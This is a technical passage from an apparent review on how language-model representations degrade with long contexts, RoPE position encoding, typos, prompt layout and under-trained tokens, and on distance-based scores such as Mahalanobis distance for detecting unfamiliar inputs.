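Removing a marker that a model relies on may disturb it in other ways, so the first experiment probably overstates the benefit. A sink also can't restore a lost fact. It limits how much each token's vector changes, which keeps vectors distinct but also limits how far information from a relevant clause can spread. The first token shares the same softmax with every other token, so its share of the attention weight also shrinks in a long enough text.

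### Over-squashing

A fact's position in the text also affects how well it reaches the final vector. Barbero, Banino and colleagues derive an upper limit on how strongly the final vector y_n responds to a small change in input token i:

‖∂y_n / ∂v_i‖ ≤ C · Σ_paths Π_layers ā

A path is a route that information can take from token i to the last token, moving one step per layer and never backwards in the text. Each ā is the attention weight on one step, adjusted for normalisation and the residual connection, and C is a constant.

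Early tokens have many more paths to the last token's final vector than later tokens do. With five tokens and three layers, 15 paths lead there from the first token, but only one from the last. Information from later tokens is therefore more at risk of over-squashing, in which too much information has to pass through vectors of fixed size and some of it has little effect on the result.

Models often find facts at the beginning or end of a long text more easily than facts in the middle. Barbero, Banino and colleagues suggest that the beginning benefits from its many paths, and the end from a tendency, learned in training, to attend to recent tokens. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the formula gives only an upper bound on the response and its derivation treats the attention weights as independent of the input. The explanation is still a good reason to test a model with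 the same fact at several positions as well as at several text lengths, as in the test grids described later.

### Position encoding

Attention scores need some information about order, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words. Most open language models use rotary position embedding (RoPE). It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair n has its own speed ω_n. The score between a query and a key then depends on what the tokens contain and on the distance m between them:

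S(m) = Re Σ_n z_n · exp(i m ω_n)

The complex number z_n depends only on the tokens' content, and Re takes the real part.

*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives the rotation speeds for a typical setup with 64 pairs and Llama 3's settings. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair makes more than 5,200 full turns and the slowest about a hundredth of one. The fast pairs can distinguish neighbouring positions, but their contributions swing back and forth with distance. The slow pairs' contributions are steady but barely change from one token to the next.

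This can cause two kinds of failure. The first is semantic reversal, in which a change of distance alone reverses the preference between two keys. Suppose the query is "country" and the keys are "France" and "chair". The lead of "France" at distance m is

D(m) = S_France(m) − S_chair(m)

with D(0) > 0. A reversal occurs wherever D(m) < 0. The reversal probability p_rev is the share of distances, within a window of M tokens, at which this happens.

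The second is positional insensitivity, in which the score hardly changes when a key moves by one token. Wu and colleagues measure the change relative to the overall size of the coefficients:

g(m) = |S(m + 1) − S(m)| / ‖z‖

A head is insensitive at distance m if g(m) falls below a chosen threshold ζ. Such insensitivity matters when the question is which entry directly follows another in a list.

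A simple example shows why it is hard to avoid both reversals and a loss of sensitivity to position. If a slow pair contributes a steady 0.6 to the lead of "France" and a fast pair contributes cos(m) at a distance of m tokens, the lead is D(m) = 0.6 + cos(m). It starts at 1.6 but is negative at about 30% of distances. Halving the fast part gives 0.6 + 0.5 cos(m), which never falls below 0.1, so the lead never reverses. But moving by one token now changes the lead by at most 0.48 instead of 0.96. Relative to the Euclidean norm of the coefficients, the largest change falls from 0.82 to 0.61.

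### The limit on context length

The example can satisfy both requirements if the threshold is below 0.61. Wu and colleagues show that both become harder to satisfy together as the window grows. More of the pairs then complete enough turns to behave like random noise, and those that remain steady are slower and respond less to a shift of one token. To keep neighbouring positions distinct, a head must therefore put a larger share of its coefficients into fast pairs, which raises the lower limit on the risk of reversal.

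Their theorem fixes one query, two keys and two tolerances: δ for the reversal probability and ζ for the response to a one-token shift. Under certain conditions on these, there is a length M_max such that

M > M_max ⇒ p_rev(M) > δ or max_m g(m) < ζ

Here g is the response of the lead D. Beyond M_max, either reversals are too common or no distance in the window gives a large enough response.

The limit applies only within a family of "calibrated" windows, for which the theory's estimate of the noise is accurate enough. It depends on the rotation speeds, the tolerances and the calibration error, so a model has no single maximum length. It also concerns only one comparison in one head of one layer, while a model has many heads, some of which can specialise in content while others track order. Unlike earlier theories, Wu and colleagues do not assume that all pairs have similar coefficients, so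 they can apply parts of the analysis to vectors taken from real models.

### The RoPE Profiler

Wu and colleagues also used this theory to build a diagnostic tool, the RoPE Profiler. While a model works through an ordinary benchmark, the tool stores some of its queries and keys. It then holds these vectors fixed and calculates what their scores would be at other distances. This requires only rotations and sums, so the model does not have to process any more text.

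The tool reports a Positional Score, which is the average of g(m) over distances and pairs of tokens, and a Semantic Score, which is one minus the average reversal probability. It estimates that probability for sets of one query and two keys by treating the fast pairs as Gaussian noise. Because the scores have different scales, Wu and colleagues rank tasks on each and compare the ranks. A task that ranks worse on the Semantic Score than on the Positional Score counts as mainly semantic.

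They profiled Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49 task settings. Reasoning tasks mostly suffered from reversal, and tasks that involve retrieving several items mostly suffered from insensitivity. The two models' rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.66. The main exception was tasks that involve finding an item next to a given one. Three of these ranked among the most semantic for Qwen but between 34th and 38th for Llama, so the tool's results depend on the model as well as the task.

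The ranking also suggests a repair. Wu and colleagues weakened the fast pairs or stopped them from rotating for tasks prone to reversal, and strengthened the fast pairs for the other tasks. They changed only the heads that mattered for the task and did not retrain the model. Accuracy rose by up to 20 percentage points for Qwen and 25 for Llama.

For each task, Wu and colleagues tried several strengths and reported the best result, measured on the same examples they used to choose the strength. Accuracy improved in 63% of the settings for Qwen and 65% for Llama. Picking the best of several strengths would produce improvements in more than half of the settings even if accuracy changed only at random. Choosing the strength on one set of examples and measuring the gain on another would give a fairer estimate.

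The profiler could in principle score single inputs, but these experiments compare whole tasks. They do not test whether a low score predicts a wrong answer to a particular question, which is what a monitor would need. A per-input version would also have to separate lost information from the effects of length itself, which confound other detection scores too.

### What length does to accuracy

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether models could still use information they could find. They used short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, along with a variable-summing task. They put irrelevant text between each problem's evidence and its question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite both word for word.

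Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly from inputs of 30,000 tokens, the same number as when the inputs were short, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Du and colleagues measured accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85% across their experiments.

They then removed the distraction. In one version, they masked the padding so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, which stayed as far apart as before. The table shows accuracy without padding and with 30,000 masked tokens.

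| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Summing variables | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
| General knowledge | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

Masked tokens get no attention, so diluted attention cannot explain these losses. The obvious remaining cause is the distance between evidence and question, which suggests that position encoding is involved. Du and colleagues relate the losses to a bias in the positions on which models are trained.

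Another version of the experiment put blank spaces before the evidence and kept the evidence next to the question, so the distance between them stayed constant. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Diluted attention is a more likely cause here, because the model could attend to 30,000 extra tokens. There are therefore probably at least two separate problems. Masking itself may also do some harm, since Llama lost 50 points on programming with masked tokens and only 19.4 with visible blank spaces.

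These models are small and old, and blank-space padding did less harm to the larger proprietary models of the time. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 scored 6 to 9 points higher on school mathematics with padding than without it.

### Reciting the evidence first

If a model can recite the evidence but not use it over a long distance, it can copy the evidence into a new, short prompt and answer from that. This addresses dilution and position encoding together, because the new prompt has few tokens and short distances. The model must first find the relevant evidence in the long context.

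Reciting before answering raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7% on school mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of padding. Du and colleagues also tried the method with GPT-4o on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a standard long-context benchmark. The largest gain was from 68.4% to 72.4%, at 32,000 tokens.

The method depends on accurate retrieval. If the model leaves out a necessary clause, the second prompt gives it no way to recover. The paper does not report RULER results for the small open models because they performed worse when they failed to retrieve the evidence.

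Since the model can recite the problem word for word, the vectors of earlier tokens must still contain it. The failure therefore resembles the utilisation failures in images, where the visual tokens favoured the correct answer but the model did not use them, and a probe on the evidence tokens might not detect it.

### Newer models and harder tasks

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. It distinguished three abilities. Recall means finding a fact in the text. State tracking means following a series of changes, such as balls under cups that keep swapping places. Pattern learning means inferring a tendency, such as how a particular chess player moves, from many examples.

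Recall stayed fairly steady as inputs grew, and the proprietary models had almost perfect recall even at 512,000 tokens. State tracking declined throughout. Pattern learning sometimes improved at first, as the models got more examples, and then declined. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, some models lost up to 80% of their original score on these tasks.

Even the proprietary models often did no better than simple guessing strategies at 512,000 tokens on tasks involving swapped cups, piles of coins and lists of market orders. Yen and colleagues ran them at medium reasoning effort and told them not to write code, though code would make these tasks much easier. Raising the limit on reasoning from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but a further increase to 32,000 did not.

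These declines are weaker evidence of degraded representations than the ones Du and colleagues found. A longer cup game contains more swaps, so the model has to track more changes as well as read more text. If a model follows each relevant swap correctly 99% of the time, it follows 100 in a row without an error only 37% of the time, even if its representations are equally good at every length. Du and colleagues kept the problem the same and changed only the padding.

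LEAPS shows that near-perfect recall on long texts does not guarantee other long-context abilities. Its results describe the models of mid-2026 and do not cover GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, which may do better.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLBench-V*, found almost no relation between input length and success. Their 3,443 tasks combine text with images, tables and maps. The correlation between the number of tokens and the score was −0.004 for Qwen3.6-27B. It was −0.122 for InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, because financial reports that exceeded the model's context window scored zero. Without those reports, the correlation was slightly positive for both models. Wei and colleagues conclude that length matters only when an input exceeds the usable limit.

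This is compatible with the padding experiments, because the long and short inputs in CLBench-V are different tasks. If the longer tasks are easier in other ways, that could hide an effect of length. Scores were also low (the best overall was 0.285 out of 1), which leaves less room for length to lower them further. Du and colleagues' design is better suited to finding an effect of length. Wei and colleagues show that length alone may be a poor predictor of which answers are wrong in a varied workload.

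### Does confidence fall too?

Some failures on long inputs are easy to notice. A service can reject a text that exceeds the context window, and a Qwen 3.5 model in LEAPS used up its reasoning budget before it gave an answer. In an example from Du and colleagues, a model restated that x1 = 100 and x2 = x1, then replied that it could not determine x3 because it did not have the value of x2. This reply contradicts what the model had just restated, but the failure is easy to notice because the model did not confidently give a wrong number.

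For ordinary wrong answers, there is little direct evidence on whether confidence falls as accuracy does. Du and colleagues and Wei and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence. LEAPS includes one forecasting task that penalises misplaced confidence, but that task's score combines confidence with accuracy.

The closest evidence suggests that additional context can make models more confident. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compares models' confidence ratings for their partial solutions to the same problems under different context conditions. The models gave the highest possible rating significantly more often in every other condition than in the baseline. But the ratings were not calibrated against accuracy, so they don't show how much of the increase was unjustified.

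Other results are less direct. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that the calibration error of token probabilities rose from about 0.2 near the start of a long answer to above 0.5 near its end. The growing context was the model's own output, not a document from a user. Simple recalibration methods that group answers by confidence avoided the rise. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) reports that models are overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks. This finding concerns difficulty in general, but if added length makes a task harder, confidence would likely fall less than accuracy.

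Averaging can also hide the problem. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a language model predicts a text, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) cites evidence that perplexity can stay low even when a model cannot access the relevant information. Suppose 10 tokens out of 10,000 depend on a distant clause, and losing the clause lowers the probability of each from 0.9 to 0.01. The model gets all ten wrong, but its perplexity over the whole text rises by less than half a percent.

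## Unusual wording, formats and tokens

Short texts can also cause problems when their spelling or layout is unusual. A program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the language model receives these tokens instead of letters. The model then looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs according to a fixed list of rules. Common words usually end up as one token and rare words as several.

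A typo prevents some of these merges. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) shows what happens to "development", which is normally a single token:

| Typo | Tokens |
|---|---|
| develpoment | de, vel, p, oment |
| develoment | de, vel, oment |
| develfopment | dev, elf, op, ment |

None of these pieces means "development", and "elf" means something else. Even so, models often recover the word. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that when a word is split into single characters, attention in the early layers combines them into a representation of the whole word. Larger models handle broken words better, according to *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024), but changes to the letters still do more harm than changes to the split.

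A typo changes both a word's spelling and how the word is split into tokens. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) describes a way to separate the two effects. For example, the typo "youneg" is split into "you" and "neg", so the fair comparison is with the correct word "young" also split into two tokens.

### Telling true statements from false ones

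In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether changes in wording or spelling damage the factual information in a model's activations. They altered statements known to be true or false and measured how well the activations still separated the true ones from the false ones.

Haller and colleagues used ten open models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets. True-False consists of simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. The other three are question sets: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), OpenBookQA (questions that need some reasoning) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The researchers joined each question in these sets to one of its candidate answers.

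Some alterations added noise, either as one to five random character edits or as stray punctuation marks at intervals that shrank in steps from 25 characters to 5. Others negated the statement, reordered its clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or machine-translated it into French or Spanish.

A linear probe and a small non-linear one read the activations at the last token of each statement. A third measure, P(True), uses the model's output instead. The model sees six worked examples and then has to label the statement A for correct or B for incorrect. The score is

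P(True) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two letters. In total, the study trained and tested over 2,000 probes.

Most earlier studies trained a probe on one kind of text and tested it on another, but a probe that fails this test may do so even though the representation still separates true statements from false ones. Suppose true statements lie around (3, 0) and false ones around (−3, 0), and typos move them to (0, 3) and (0, −3). A probe based on the first coordinate would now do no better than chance, although the two groups are as far apart as before. A new probe trained on the altered statements would use the second coordinate and separate them perfectly. Haller and colleagues therefore trained and tested each probe on statements altered in the same way. If even the new probe does badly, true and false statements have at least partly merged at the point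 in the model where the probe is applied.

### Perplexity as a measure of unfamiliarity

Few developers publish their training data, so Haller and colleagues used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar a text is to a model. For tokens u_1 to u_N, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ_i log P(u_i | u_1, …, u_(i−1)) )

A model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

They checked this measure on OLMo, whose training data is public. For each version of the True-False dataset, they counted how often its six-word sequences appeared in that data. Average perplexity and the logarithm of the average count had a correlation of −0.69, so text with more matches tended to have lower perplexity. Separability also fell as the counts fell.

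This supports perplexity as a measure for whole datasets, though with only about a dozen data points. Perplexity is less suitable for single texts, especially those with typos or foreign words, because it averages over tokens. If a model gives a one-token word a probability of 0.001, that word has a perplexity of 1,000. If the tokenizer splits an equally improbable word into three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5, the perplexity is only 10.

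### How much separability fell

On unaltered True-False statements, all three measures reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. To summarise the decline, Haller and colleagues fitted a straight line through the results for the different versions of each dataset:

AUROC = a + β · average perplexity

A more negative slope β means that separability falls faster as the text becomes less familiar.

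| Model and measure | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, linear probe | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, non-linear probe | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) | −0.64 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, linear probe | −0.98 | −2.14 | −1.42 | −3.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, non-linear probe | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
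| Llama 3.1 70B, P(True) | −0.37 | −1.36 | −0.73 | −0.92 |

Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but with a single predictor, a standardised slope equals the correlation and cannot go below −1. The numbers must be on some other scale, plausibly percentage points of AUROC per unit of perplexity.

On that reading, a slope can be steep because perplexity changes little as well as because separability falls a lot. Suppose a typo adds 10 to the total negative log-probability of a text with a perplexity of 10. Perplexity rises to 16.5 if the text has 20 tokens, but only to 10.5 if it has 200. If AUROC falls by 3 points in both cases, the slope is about −0.5 for the short text and −5.9 for the long one. This may be why the three high-school history subjects in MMLU, whose questions are several times longer than most, have slopes of −1.80 to −2.04, while sociology has a slope of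 −0.57.

The same problem affects comparisons of model size. The non-linear probe's slope on True-False was −0.45 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, −0.43 for the 8-billion and −1.53 for the 70-billion. Haller and colleagues suggest that scale may make representations less robust, but larger models usually predict text better, so their perplexities may span a smaller range, which would steepen the slope.

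Gemma 3 4B appears to be the most robust model, with a non-linear slope of −0.07 on True-False. But its linear probe seems to have failed to learn anything, rather than found a perfectly stable representation, since its slope and standard error were both 0.00 on every dataset. Haller and colleagues excluded the smallest Llama from their size comparison for a similar reason, because its AUROC started at 0.59 and had little room to fall.

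The decline also occurred on MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. The non-linear probe's slope was −0.67 on these and −0.53 on all questions. The −1.76 in the table probably differs because it covers only 11 subjects, including the three with very long questions. A model can therefore answer a question correctly in its usual wording and still have a fragile representation of it. But Haller and colleagues judged correctness on the unaltered questions, so their result does not show that separability falls while the model keeps answering the altered questions correctly.

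### Is this loss silent?

With Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) had a steeper slope than either probe on three of the four datasets. The probes would have had the steeper slopes if the representation had degraded while the output stayed the same. In this model, the activations retained some information about truth that the output no longer reflected, much like the unused visual evidence in vision-language models.

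With the 70-billion-parameter model, P(True) held up better than the probes on all four datasets. Each comparison is within one model and dataset, so differences in the range of perplexity cannot explain the gap. The model computes P(True) from its own activations, so if P(True) can still separate true from false statements, the information must exist somewhere in the network, and the probes did not detect it. The probes read one token at one layer, which Haller and colleagues chose on the unaltered statements. P(True) comes from a later token, after the model has had several more tokens in which to combine information from the whole statement. For the larger model, much of the measured collapse may therefore reflect where the probes read.

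When the AUROC for P(True) falls, the failure may or may not be visible to a user. The AUROC is 0.5 if a model gives every altered statement a P(True) of 0.95, and also if it gives every one 0.5. In the first case the model is confidently wrong about all the false statements, while in the second its uncertainty is obvious. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how far the probabilities moved towards 0.5, but Haller and colleagues report only how well the probabilities rank the statements.

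The typing-error experiment by Yadav and colleagues gives more direct evidence that a model can stay confident when it fails. LLaDA's calibration error on the misspelled problems was so large, given its accuracy, that the model must have been heavily overconfident.

### Do the alterations preserve meaning?

Negation reverses the truth of a statement, although the test is meant to use harmless changes. This barely weakens the argument, because a new probe works equally well whichever group is labelled "true". Negation barely changed perplexity or the probes' AUROC, but it lowered the AUROC of P(True), so the output was more sensitive to it than the activations were.

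Translation reduced separability more than the other alterations did, without measurably raising perplexity. Haller and colleagues conclude that representations can degrade even when the text is not especially unfamiliar. But a machine translation can get a name or technical term wrong, which may make a true statement false while its label stays the same. Haller and colleagues don't describe having bilingual readers check the translations.

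Random typos can also remove information. Changing one character can turn "gold has atomic number 79" into "gold has atomic number 78". No model could then recover the original fact from the text alone, and an ideal model would judge the altered statement false. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their alterations are artificial, but not that they may remove information.

The token position at which the probe reads activations also matters. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that a typo changes activations sharply at the misspelled token and that most of the effect fades within about ten tokens. In a short statement, the last token is rarely much more than ten tokens from the typo, so a probe that reads there may still be affected.

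These probes also may not detect truth at all. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling learned knowledge. When a false answer draws on a strong learned association, the internal process resembles the one behind a correct answer. If so, typos may interfere with recall rather than with a general representation of truth. A monitor could still usefully detect that interference, but it would miss misconceptions that the model recalls fluently.

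Given these objections, the evidence supports a narrower claim than that knowledge representations collapse. In most of the models tested, changes in surface form make it harder to tell from the last token's activations whether a statement is true. It is unclear how much of that information is lost from the network as a whole.

### Tokens that training missed

Typos break a familiar word into unhelpful pieces. Other strings have a single token of their own, but that token hardly ever appears in the model's training data. This happens because developers usually build the tokenizer first, on a different and smaller collection of text where those strings are common. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which produced strange behaviour in older models.

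In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a way to find under-trained tokens from a model's weights. In most models, training changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears, apart from the effect of weight decay, a standard technique that keeps pulling weights towards zero. The embedding of a token that never appears therefore shrinks towards zero or stays near its small starting value, so an unusually short embedding is a warning sign.

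Some models use the same matrix for input embeddings and for predicting the next token. Every training step then pushes the vectors of unused tokens in a similar direction, because those tokens are never the right prediction. For these models, Land and Bartolo measured how close each token's vector is to the average vector of tokens known to be unused.

They then took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompted the model to repeat each one. A token counted as under-trained if the model never gave it more than a 1% probability. In OLMo 1.7, this test confirmed 175 of 993 candidates. Testing nearly the whole vocabulary found 191, so checking only the top 2% missed few. Llama 3 8B had 556 confirmed tokens and Qwen1.5 32B had 2,450. GPT-NeoX 20B had only 10, probably because its developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same data.

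These tokens are a clear case of degradation that starts at the first vector. A short embedding is an extreme form of shrinkage, and normalisation in later layers may scale it up in whatever arbitrary direction it has left. According to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), earlier work also found unusual attention patterns and middle-layer activations when a model processed such tokens. The output can still be fluent. Land and Bartolo report that OpenAI models older than GPT-4o replaced some of these strings with invented text and then could not tell the original from their own wrong version.

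*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a broader test on newer models, counting a token as faulty if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this test, 17.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary and 11.9% of Qwen3.8-27B's were faulty. Many of these tokens are probably well trained, since a model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. But some faults affect answers to ordinary questions. One model described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, though it correctly described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome".

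Tang and colleagues repaired such tokens without changing the model. For each faulty token, they searched for a different split of the same string into tokens the model handles well, and substituted those before the text reached the network. Across ten models, this fixed 85.1% of the faulty tokens and broke none of the normal ones. The models could already process the repaired strings when they were split differently, so the fault lay in the vector for the original token or in how the network processed it.

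The repair has to be specific to each token. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules that produce faulty tokens, they fixed 37 to 41% of those tokens but broke 6 to 10% of the normal ones. For example, deleting the rule for the fragment "rastructure" also split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, which the model handled badly.

Under-trained tokens are among the easiest cases for a monitor because each model has a finite number of them. A developer can list them once and check every input against the list. No such list exists for typos or unusual phrasings.

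### Prompt layout

Changes that leave every word intact can also affect a model's answers. In the best-known result, Sclar and colleagues (2024) varied only separators, capitals and spacing. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that their largest accuracy gap between equivalent layouts was 76 percentage points. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which no format was best everywhere and the more capable model was less sensitive. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) still found large effects, with accuracy shifting by as much as 30 points when only the character separating the examples in a prompt changed.

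*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. A language model judged samples of every kind of alteration, and experts also checked the riskiest ones. The alterations preserved all the crucial information in 99.8% of the cases judged, so this is a cleaner test than adding random typos without checking them. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful alteration of each type.

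| Model | Typos and word changes | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models were much less sensitive to stray characters than the small Llama, but about as sensitive to changes within words. Claude's average loss from typos, missing short words and extra spaces fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points when it could reason before answering. The table reports the worst alteration of each type, so a typical one would have a smaller effect. GPT-5 might also do better with more reasoning, and the test did not include newer models such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

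These are measurements of answers, and a changed answer does not imply that the representation has degraded. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared four models on seven tasks, with the same question presented in five formats. Sensitivity differed sharply between models, and much of the difference in accuracy came from replies that the scoring program could not parse. A model that gives the right answer in the wrong place has a formatting problem, which is usually easy to notice.

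Low confidence may also warn that an answer depends on the prompt's wording. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which answers with higher decoding confidence were more stable across prompts. A simple check that follows from this research is to ask the same question in two layouts and treat disagreement as a reason for caution. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both layouts can lead to the same mistake.

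### Rare languages and file formats

The translation experiment used French and Spanish, which are common in training data, so it provides little evidence about languages with few speakers online. Under-trained tokens provide some indirect evidence. Land and Bartolo found that those in Llama 2 were mostly long non-English words, and that Gemma had many fragments from various scripts. Qwen's vocabulary included Korean characters that are valid but never occur in normal text. A multilingual vocabulary can therefore include tokens that the model has learned little about. These findings concern single tokens, and do not show how often a model gives confident wrong answers in languages with few speakers online.

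In GPT-2, the tokens for the tab and the carriage return appeared to be untrained. In Mistral's models, many under-trained tokens were punctuation marks followed by a carriage return. Windows programs often end each line of a text file with a carriage return and a newline, while Linux programs use only the newline. Two copies of a program that look identical on screen can therefore give a model different tokens, some of which it has hardly seen. Land and Bartolo recommend processing text the same way when training the tokenizer and when training and using the model. Converting line endings before a file reaches the model would be a simple precaution, although these examples come from models released in 2024 or earlier.

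## Measuring how far a representation lies from familiar ones

A developer can list a model's under-trained tokens in advance, but not every odd photo or sentence. To catch those, a monitor needs a score that works on any input. The common approach is to store the representations of some familiar inputs, called the reference set, and measure how far each new representation lies from them. There are several ways to measure this distance, and they can detect different forms of degradation.

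### Mahalanobis distance

Representations vary more in some directions than in others, so the same distance can be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another. Suppose the familiar red cars are centred on (3, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.25 vertically. A car at (5, 0) is 2 units from the centre, and a car at (3, 1) is only 1 unit away. But the first is 2 standard deviations from the centre and the second is 4. If the familiar red cars follow a bell curve in each direction, independently, about 14% of them are at least as many standard deviations out as the first car, but only about one in 3,000 are as far out as the second.

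The Mahalanobis distance extends this to any number of dimensions. Kimin Lee and three colleagues proposed it as a detector for neural networks in 2018. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe the version now in common use, which reads the last layer before the logits. It computes the mean representation μ_c of each class c over the training inputs. It then pools the deviations of all training inputs from their own class means into one covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the vectors spread in each direction. The score of a new representation h is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

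s(h) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

For the two cars above, the scores are 4 and 16.

The method needs labelled training inputs only once, to estimate the means and Σ. After that, it adds little computation, but it needs access to the model's activations, which commercial services rarely give. Kang, Bakman and colleagues therefore class it as a white-box method.

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposes a variant of Mahalanobis distance for detecting unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones. It fits an additional bell curve to all the training data, ignoring the classes, and subtracts the distance to that curve from the distance to the nearest class. Oddities unrelated to the classes raise both distances, so the subtraction largely cancels their effect. This relative distance improved AUROC by up to 15% on a task with genetic sequences.

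### When a vector's length misleads the distance

The formula assumes that every class scatters to the same extent, but Müller and Hein found that this assumption often fails in image classifiers. In some, the length of the representation varies strongly both between and within classes.

Suppose the vectors of one class have an average length of 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and those of another have an average length of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With equal numbers of examples, the pooled standard deviation is about 2.2. A vector that points in the second class's direction but has a length of only 0.2 is 3.6 standard deviations below that class's average length when measured with the class's own standard deviation, but only 0.8 when measured with the pooled one, so the pooled measure makes it look like a typical member of the class.

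Müller and Hein found that in SwinV2, a vision transformer, images with short representations got low scores whether they were familiar or not. Black or single-colour images activate a network weakly, so they often went undetected. In 17 tests with synthetic images like these, the Mahalanobis distance failed 5, 10 and 14 on three different models. A test counted as failed if at least 10% of the images were accepted as familiar.

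Their remedy is to divide every representation by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the score:

ĥ = h / ‖h‖

With this change, the three models failed none of the 17 tests.

Normalising discards length, so the normalised distance can detect vectors that are too short only if their direction is also unusual. It cannot detect pure shrinkage. For example, the shrunken red car at (0.2, 0) and a typical one at (3, 0) both become (1, 0). Real shrinkage probably changes the direction as well, as it did in the networks that Kang, Setlur and colleagues studied.

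### Neighbours, residuals, length and energy

A class mean can itself be an unusual place. Suppose red vans cluster around (3, 4) and red sports cars around (3, −4). Their mean is (3, 0), where there are no familiar cars, yet the Mahalanobis distance treats a vector there as perfectly typical. The nearest-neighbour distance, which Yiyou Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids this by comparing a vector with individual examples:

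s(h) = ‖ĥ − ĥ_(k)‖

Here ĥ_(k) is the k-th closest vector in the reference set after all vectors are scaled to length 1. The vector at (3, 0) becomes (1, 0), which is about 0.9 from the centres of both clusters. The method needs no class labels and doesn't assume that the vectors follow a bell curve, but it has to store the reference vectors and search them for every input.

Another approach is to find the few directions in which familiar representations vary most and measure what lies outside them. If the columns of P are those directions and c is a central point, the residual is

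r(h) = ‖(I − PPᵀ)(h − c)‖

ViM, a method from 2022, combines the residual with the logits. It treats αr as the logit of an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, and its score is that class's softmax probability:

s = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σ_k exp(z_k))

The constant α scales the extra logit so that its average over the training data equals the average of the largest real logit. For the cars with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, the average residual is 0.8 and the average largest logit is about 3, so α is 3.75. A familiar car scores about 0.5. The displaced car at (3, 8) has an extra logit of 30, so its score is almost exactly 1. A car at (0.2, 0.8), whose useful signal has faded while the rest is unchanged, scores 0.91.

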